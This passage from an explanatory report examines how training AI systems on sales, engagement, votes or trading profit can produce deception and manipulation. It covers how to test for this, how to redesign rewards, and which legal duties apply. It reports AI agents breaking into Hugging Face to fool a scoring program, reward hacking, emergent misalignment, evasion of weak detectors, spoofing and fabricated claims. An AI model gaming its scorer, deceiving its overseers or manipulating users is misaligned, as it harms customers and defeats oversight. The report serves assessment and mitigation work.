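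El and Zou use the term "emergent misalignment" in their subtitle, but they looked for faults only in the kinds of text their models had learned to write. Wei and colleagues also tested other persuasion tasks and found more invented claims there. Their results don't show how the prosecutor models would behave when they had nobody to persuade.

### Whether these objectives are worse than others

| What the model learned from | Tests outside the trained task | Result |
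|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or bad advice | Unrelated questions | Broad misalignment in many models |
| Coding tests it could cheat | Unrelated questions and tasks | Broad misalignment in two experiments, but only deception and sabotage of oversight in Wang and colleagues' |
| Satisfaction of simulated therapy users | Unrelated tests of deception | Some increase when many users were biased |
| Persuading a juror | Other persuasion tasks | More invented claims |
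| Sales, votes or engagement | None published, it seems | Unknown |
| Trading profit or forecast accuracy | None published, it seems | Unknown |

None of this evidence suggests that training a model to pursue attention, profit or votes changes it more widely than training it for other objectives. The documented effects of training on coding are worse, but that may only be because researchers have looked for them there.

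In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software weaknesses. This is the most serious recent case. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The research organisation METR investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

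The report can't establish which part of the agents' training led to this, because it didn't cover earlier incidents in training. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. Still, the incident shows that a model can go to great lengths for a score without being rewarded for attention, profit or votes.

Training on ordinary tasks can also reward deception. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), agents learned role-playing, online shopping and question answering from raters who saw only part of what the agents did. Training for success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks. The experiments measured deception only within these tasks, so they don't show that the agents' aims had changed elsewhere. But they suggest that an assessor learns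 more from asking what the rater can't see than from asking whether the objective is commercial.

An agent trained to sell is scored by its customers, so it has to learn about people, whereas an agent trained to pass coding tests has to learn about a program. If the habit of working out how to fool the scorer spread to other tasks, the sales agent would have more practice at fooling people. This is a reason to test persuasive agents first, though nobody has shown that they turn out worse.

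### How to run the test

The assessor needs to compare the finished model with a copy saved just before training on the objective. Both should answer the same questions with the same instructions and settings. Without the earlier copy, the assessor can't tell whether bad answers come from training on the objective or from the model's original training.

A third model should be a control trained on a harmless reward. For the headphone seller, the company could use the same product descriptions but reward pitches for being easy to read. The control has to change about as much as the seller did. One measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

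$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply that the trained model writes, and $\pi$ is the probability that each version gives to that reply. If $D$ is 20 for the seller and 2 for the control, the control has hardly moved and the comparison is unfair. It is also worth training a fourth model on sales with the false pitches removed before each update, which resembles Jose and Stastny's control with the loopholes closed. If the ordinary seller becomes misaligned and this one doesn't, the false claims are the likely cause.

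The company should repeat each kind of training several times because results vary between runs. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment scores for models trained in the same way ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. With three models trained to sell and three controls, all the sales models would score worse than all the controls by chance in 1 of 20 experiments. With five of each, this would happen in 1 of 252.

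The test questions should have little to do with the trained task. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) shows a good way to choose them. It started with 64 questions, removed any that were close to finance, physical danger or other subjects in the training examples, and kept 35. It also grouped similar questions so that several versions of one question didn't count as separate evidence. For a model trained to sell, the assessor would remove anything about money, shopping or advertising.

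Another language model can grade the answers, with people checking a sample. The assessor should count incoherent answers separately, because a broken model isn't necessarily misaligned. Detecting rare faults takes many answers. Evans points out that even one seriously misaligned reply in a thousand would affect a lot of people if a billion used the model. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in a thousand, the assessor needs about 3,000 answers, none of them seriously misaligned.

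A model that gives aligned answers to ordinary questions can still be misaligned, because the misalignment may appear only in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 25% of the time when told to write its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, models trained on a mixture of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers only when the topic was fish or the sea.

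A model trained to sell headphones might likewise behave well until someone asks for an answer in the form of a product pitch. The assessor should put the unrelated questions into the format used in training, such as a pitch, a campaign speech or a table of trades. The original model and the control should get the same reformatted questions, because the format may encourage exaggeration in any model.

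The test also has to include tasks in which the model takes actions. Dubiński and colleagues report that after Anthropic gave its cheating models further safety training on chat, the models looked fine in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests with actions. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 tasks from 28 professional settings, each in a neutral version and a version with a temptation to deceive, such as pressure or a reward.

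Suppose the original model deceives in 8% of the neutral tasks and 20% of the tempting ones, and the seller deceives in 10% and 40%. Temptation then raises the rate of deception by 12 points in the original model and 30 in the seller. If it still raises the control's rate by about 12 points, the sales objective is probably responsible for the larger effect in the seller.

AI systems that forecast or advise also need to be tested for hidden loyalties. Evans's research found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in its maker, Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. An assessor can ask for the same forecast before and after training, changing only whose financial interests are involved, to see whether training has widened the difference between the answers.

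Standard capability tests won't detect the problem, since Hu and colleagues' models became less honest without getting worse at mathematics or programming. Testing a small model isn't a safe substitute for testing the real one either. Evans says researchers don't yet understand well how the problem changes with a model's strength, but that stronger models aren't immune and are better at deception when the problem occurs.

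If both the seller and the control get worse, the sales reward probably isn't the cause. If only the seller gets worse, the company can look for the part of the training that caused the change. The Decoder reports that METR recommends *ablation tests* for this, in which researchers remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. The company could leave out pitches with invented claims in one run and pitches that play on customers' fears in another, then ask both models the same unrelated questions.

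## Changing the objective and limiting the system

If a system's reward caused the problem, its owners should change the reward. A learned goal or habit can persist after that change, so the owners may also need limits that apply regardless of what the system has learned. Every remedy has drawbacks, and several only move the problem elsewhere.

### Shortening the horizon

The simplest change is to stop crediting actions with later rewards. In the news app, setting $g$, the weight on tomorrow's click, to zero removes the incentive to give readers a taste for sensational stories. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a system can't learn a manipulation that takes ten steps if its training counts rewards over fewer than ten.

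They also show that a short horizon can hide the costs of influence. Suppose a misleading headline gets a click with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an honest one, but costs the app some of the reader's trust. The chance of a click tomorrow then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Misleading the reader pays when

$$0.6 + 0.3g > 0.5 + 0.5g, \quad \text{that is, when } g < 0.5.$$

A short horizon gives the app an incentive to show clickbait, while a long one gives it an incentive to develop users' taste for sensational content. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

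*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that aims to give a system foresight without training it on long-term outcomes. The method rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Later outcomes do not affect the reward. For the news app, an editor could judge whether today's article will serve the reader well next month, and training would ignore next month's clicks.

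In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

MONA doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering someone in a single reply, because that takes only one step. The system can also earn reward by impressing the overseer. It won't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, which is why Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. A company that uses MONA would also reintroduce optimization over a long horizon if it chose between versions of the system by monthly clicks.

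### Giving no credit for changing the person

A system can keep a long horizon if training ignores whatever it gains by changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by asking the builders to name the *delicate* parts of the world. These are parts, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

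$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U(a, Z_{\bar a})\,\right],$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed under some default action $\bar a$.

If the news app's default is a careful article, training scores tomorrow's click as if the reader had never developed a taste for sensational articles. Two sensational articles then earn $0.4 + 0.4g$, while two careful ones earn $0.5 + 0.5g$, which is more at any horizon.

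Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent gets no credit for clearing the path, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to cause the fall, but also no reason to prevent or reverse it.

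The same approach could work against a pump and dump. In the earlier example, a trader made 40p a share by buying until the price had risen £1 and then selling. If the builders counted the full cost of buying but valued the sale as if the purchases hadn't moved the price, the same trades would show a loss of about 60p a share.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. The method only makes people safe if unintended influence is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and acknowledge is hard to prove.

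The method also depends on knowing what the reward would have been if the person had stayed on the default course. Over more than one step, builders can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or strong assumptions. They must also list everything delicate. If they list political beliefs but forget loneliness, the system can still gain by making people lonely.

### Penalising shifts in preferences

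Penalizing a recommender for changing people's preferences also covers changes that are side effects. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on logs of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model predicts how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender before it is deployed.

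The researchers then decide which preference changes to trust by using two reference points: the preferences people started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. For each item a person chooses, the new reward adds its value under the person's current preferences to its values under the two reference points. An item earns less reward if the person would like it only under their current, changed preferences.

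The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they could see.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

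As the first row shows, users engaged most with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, but what they chose had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty more than doubled the sum, as expected, since training aimed to increase it. Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight, though few companies would agree.

A real company would have to rely on the learned model, because it can't see anyone's true preferences. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well they did. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for an unpenalised recommender trained in the learned simulator, when the true figure was 3.36. An assessor could therefore use such a model to compare versions but shouldn't accept its estimate of how much harm a version does.

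The researchers also chose a setting in which long-horizon training would shift preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders shift them. The penalty applies to welcome changes too, so a music service would lose reward for introducing someone to jazz, even if they came to love it.

### Penalising flagged conduct

Builders who can't measure preferences can still penalise conduct that a detector flags, such as inventing a claim. They then have to set the size of the penalty based on how much of that conduct the detector misses.

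Suppose fabrication adds 0.10 to a seller's average reward and a detector catches 60% of it. If each fabrication caught carries a penalty $P$, fabrication lowers the average reward when $0.6P > 0.10$, so $P$ must be above about 0.17. If a subtler fabrication, such as a misleading comparison with a real product, adds the same 0.10 but the detector catches only 10% of it, the penalty must be above 1.0.

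| | Share caught | Penalty needed | Net gain with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fabrication | 60% | Above 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Subtle fabrication | 10% | Above 1.0 | +0.08 |

A builder who sets the penalty at 0.2 will see flagged claims disappear. But training now favours subtly misleading claims, which still earn 0.08 more than honest ones. The dashboard looks better, though customers may be no better off.

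Raising the penalty to 1.1 would make both kinds of fabrication unprofitable if the detector never flagged an honest pitch. If it flags 5% of honest pitches, they are penalized too, so the deterrent depends on the difference between the two flagging rates. Deterring subtle fabrication then takes a penalty above $0.10/(0.10-0.05) = 2.0$. If the detector flags honest pitches as often as subtle lies, no penalty is large enough to deter those lies. It would be better to improve the detector. With a penalty of 0.2 and no false alarms, it would have to catch more than half of subtle fabrications to make them unprofitable.

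A penalty that is slightly too small may change nothing. *IncentRL* (2026) works through a single choice between an action that earns a reward of 1 and an action that earns no reward but matches the builders' preferences. The best choice switches abruptly from the first action to the second when the weight on those preferences passes about 0.72. A builder who tries only weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 could wrongly conclude that the penalty doesn't work.

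Penalties made Wei and colleagues' prosecutors less dishonest without destroying their persuasiveness, though some lies remained. An assessor should keep a second detector, or a team of human fact-checkers, out of training to test whether a model has merely learned what the first detector misses.

### Limits outside the reward

A penalty is only one part of the reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. A limit enforced by separate software applies however large the gain is, and it works even if nobody finds out what the system has learned. For example, a forecaster that held 10,000 contracts on a candidate gained $2,000 by publishing an exaggerated forecast. With a cap of 500 contracts, it would have gained only $100.

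Removing an ability can work even better. Byrd's trading program didn't spoof when it could only buy, sell or wait. But a firm that removes orders that wait to be filled also loses their honest uses, and a cap on holdings can interfere with a legitimate large trade. Limits also need to cover every way the system can trade. If a cap applies to each account separately and the system can trade through five accounts, its total limit is five times the cap. Market-wide trading halts can help when many firms' systems fail together, but they don't replace a firm's own limits.

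Human approval suits rare, important actions, such as an unusually large order or a new campaign message, but it is expensive for frequent ones. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each sales message can check 960 in an eight-hour day, so a company that sends 50,000 a day would need more than fifty reviewers. It could instead have people approve templates and let software check the product facts in each message. The company shouldn't train the system on the reviewers' decisions without checking the results independently, because that would reward the system for learning what gets past them.

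### When a system can change what people want

All these remedies assume that someone can tell unwanted influence from welcome change. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows why this is difficult with the example of Bob, who doesn't want his feed to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. After three exposures the total is positive, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment should convert him.

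The same mathematics could describe two cases that many people would judge differently. In Bob's case, it seems obvious that the original Bob should decide. But if a man hates exercise, starts running because an app nags him, and comes to love it, many people would side with the later man.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing whose judgement counts.

| Standard | Main weakness |
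|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influence pays if its later rewards are large enough |
| The person at the end | Any influence can pass if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The system may lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
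| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person |
| Every version of the person, compared with inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that passes |

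Even the third standard, which seems to leave people as they are, can change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he finds that he hates being a poet. The system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

Under the last standard, which the researchers propose themselves, a policy passes if no version of the person would rate it below doing nothing. The system then picks a passing policy that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. Converting Bob fails because the original Bob objects, but unfortunately the running app fails too.

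Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so a standard that often recommends inaction is of little use. They would let systems influence people within limits set by *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's own preferences may change. Someone might accept encouragement to exercise but not flattery or deception. The proposed limits include how far a system may set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and how much the person would regret the outcome, judged by the preferences they end up with.

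The second limit has the same weakness as judging by the person at the end, because Bob has no regrets once he has been converted. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, but someone still has to decide how much of each is tolerable. They acknowledge that their framework isn't a complete formalisation.

People's stated preferences can change for reasons other than influence. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) finds that some people's moral judgements shifted over time, and argues that developers need to know why before they respond. Newer answers deserve more weight if people have thought further, but training should smooth out the variation if it is random.

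*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) addresses the narrower problem that an assistant rewarded for completing whatever users ask can gain by persuading them to ask for something easier. The paper suggests building systems that rank outcomes within one set of instructions but have no preference between sets, so the assistant would have no reason to steer users from one request to another. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

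Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another without a theory that settles these questions. An assessor can require the company to write down which changes it is trying to produce and to ask users beforehand whether they want them. The provider of a language course can easily do this, but a company whose feed makes people angrier can't plausibly claim that they signed up for it. Many commercial cases are also easier than Bob's. For example, a customer who finds out that a battery lasts half as long as promised is unlikely to be glad of the lie.

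### Which legal duties apply

Some kinds of influence are illegal whatever theory of preferences one holds. The legal duties fall mostly on the companies that build or use a system, and the assessor's findings can show whether those companies are complying.

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1984 statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is important to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Sayyed (2026) notes that AI products aren't exempt, citing FTC cases about misleading claims for what they could do. A retailer can therefore be liable for a battery life that its AI system invented, even if no employee wrote or approved the claim. Section 5 governs business conduct, so it generally doesn't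 cover a campaign's appeal for votes.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed guidance on the aims of AI systems. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that steering a system's output against consumers' reasonable expectations may deceive them. Truthful statements about the system's aims may prevent this. By this reasoning, a shopping assistant that claims to find the best product but is rewarded for sales commissions would be an obvious target of the policy.

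The FTC's main argument in the proposal, however, is that a company may deceive consumers by steering a model to comply with state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, calls this suggestion false. The FTC took comments until 31 July, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). As BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out, a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, so the assessor should rely on section 5 itself.

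In the EU, Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, an assessor doesn't have to prove that the system has a learned goal. A system that manipulates someone into buying overpriced headphones probably doesn't cause enough harm to be banned, but a therapy chatbot that encourages a relapse might.

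This ban has applied since February 2025. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left the ban in place. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they also added two prohibitions concerning sexual imagery to Article 5. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. The Act also binds importers, distributors and companies that use the systems.

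The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them, in addition to providing the data access and unprofiled feeds already described. The risks include harm to elections, public debate and people's mental well-being, and the steps can include changing the recommender. An assessor can use these provisions to ask for evidence about the ranking objective, but they don't apply to a small retailer's sales chatbot.

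Trading rules differ on whether intent matters. Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it. If a program learned to spoof just by being rewarded for profit, prosecutors may struggle to show that any person intended it. But a firm that keeps running the program after reading an assessor's report of the fake orders will find it much harder to claim it didn't know. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, so an order can violate it without any intent to mislead. Separate EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have risk controls and trading limits.

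### Why restraint can cost a firm

A company that knows how to fix its system may still hesitate because its rivals haven't fixed theirs. Carroll and colleagues warn that economic incentives will often conflict with users' well-being, which makes an already hard design problem harder.

Suppose two shops use AI models to sell headphones. If neither lets its model invent claims, each shop makes £100,000 a month. If only one allows invented claims, it makes £120,000 and the other makes £80,000. If both allow them, returns rise, customers stop believing either shop, and each makes £90,000. Each shop therefore earns more by allowing invented claims, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both allow them than when neither does.

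A fine can reverse the incentive to cheat if its expected cost is more than the £20,000 a shop gains by cheating while its rival stays honest. If the regulator catches one month's cheating in ten, the fine has to exceed £200,000. This has the same weakness as the earlier penalty calculation, because shops will prefer the claims that regulators are least likely to catch. Regular audits of every seller would help more than a very large fine that hardly anyone expects to pay. A marketplace that hosts both shops could require these audits without waiting for a new law.

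A company may also lose less from restraint than it fears. The experiment that demoted hostile posts on X, for example, found no clear fall in engagement. A company can measure the loss in its own live test. If the test runs for months and counts returned products and closed accounts, some of the apparent gain from bad influence may disappear.

Competition can even favour honesty when customers can check claims before they buy. The honest shop could pay an independent laboratory to measure its headphones' battery life, then show the result beside the price. Its rival couldn't get the laboratory to confirm an invented figure.
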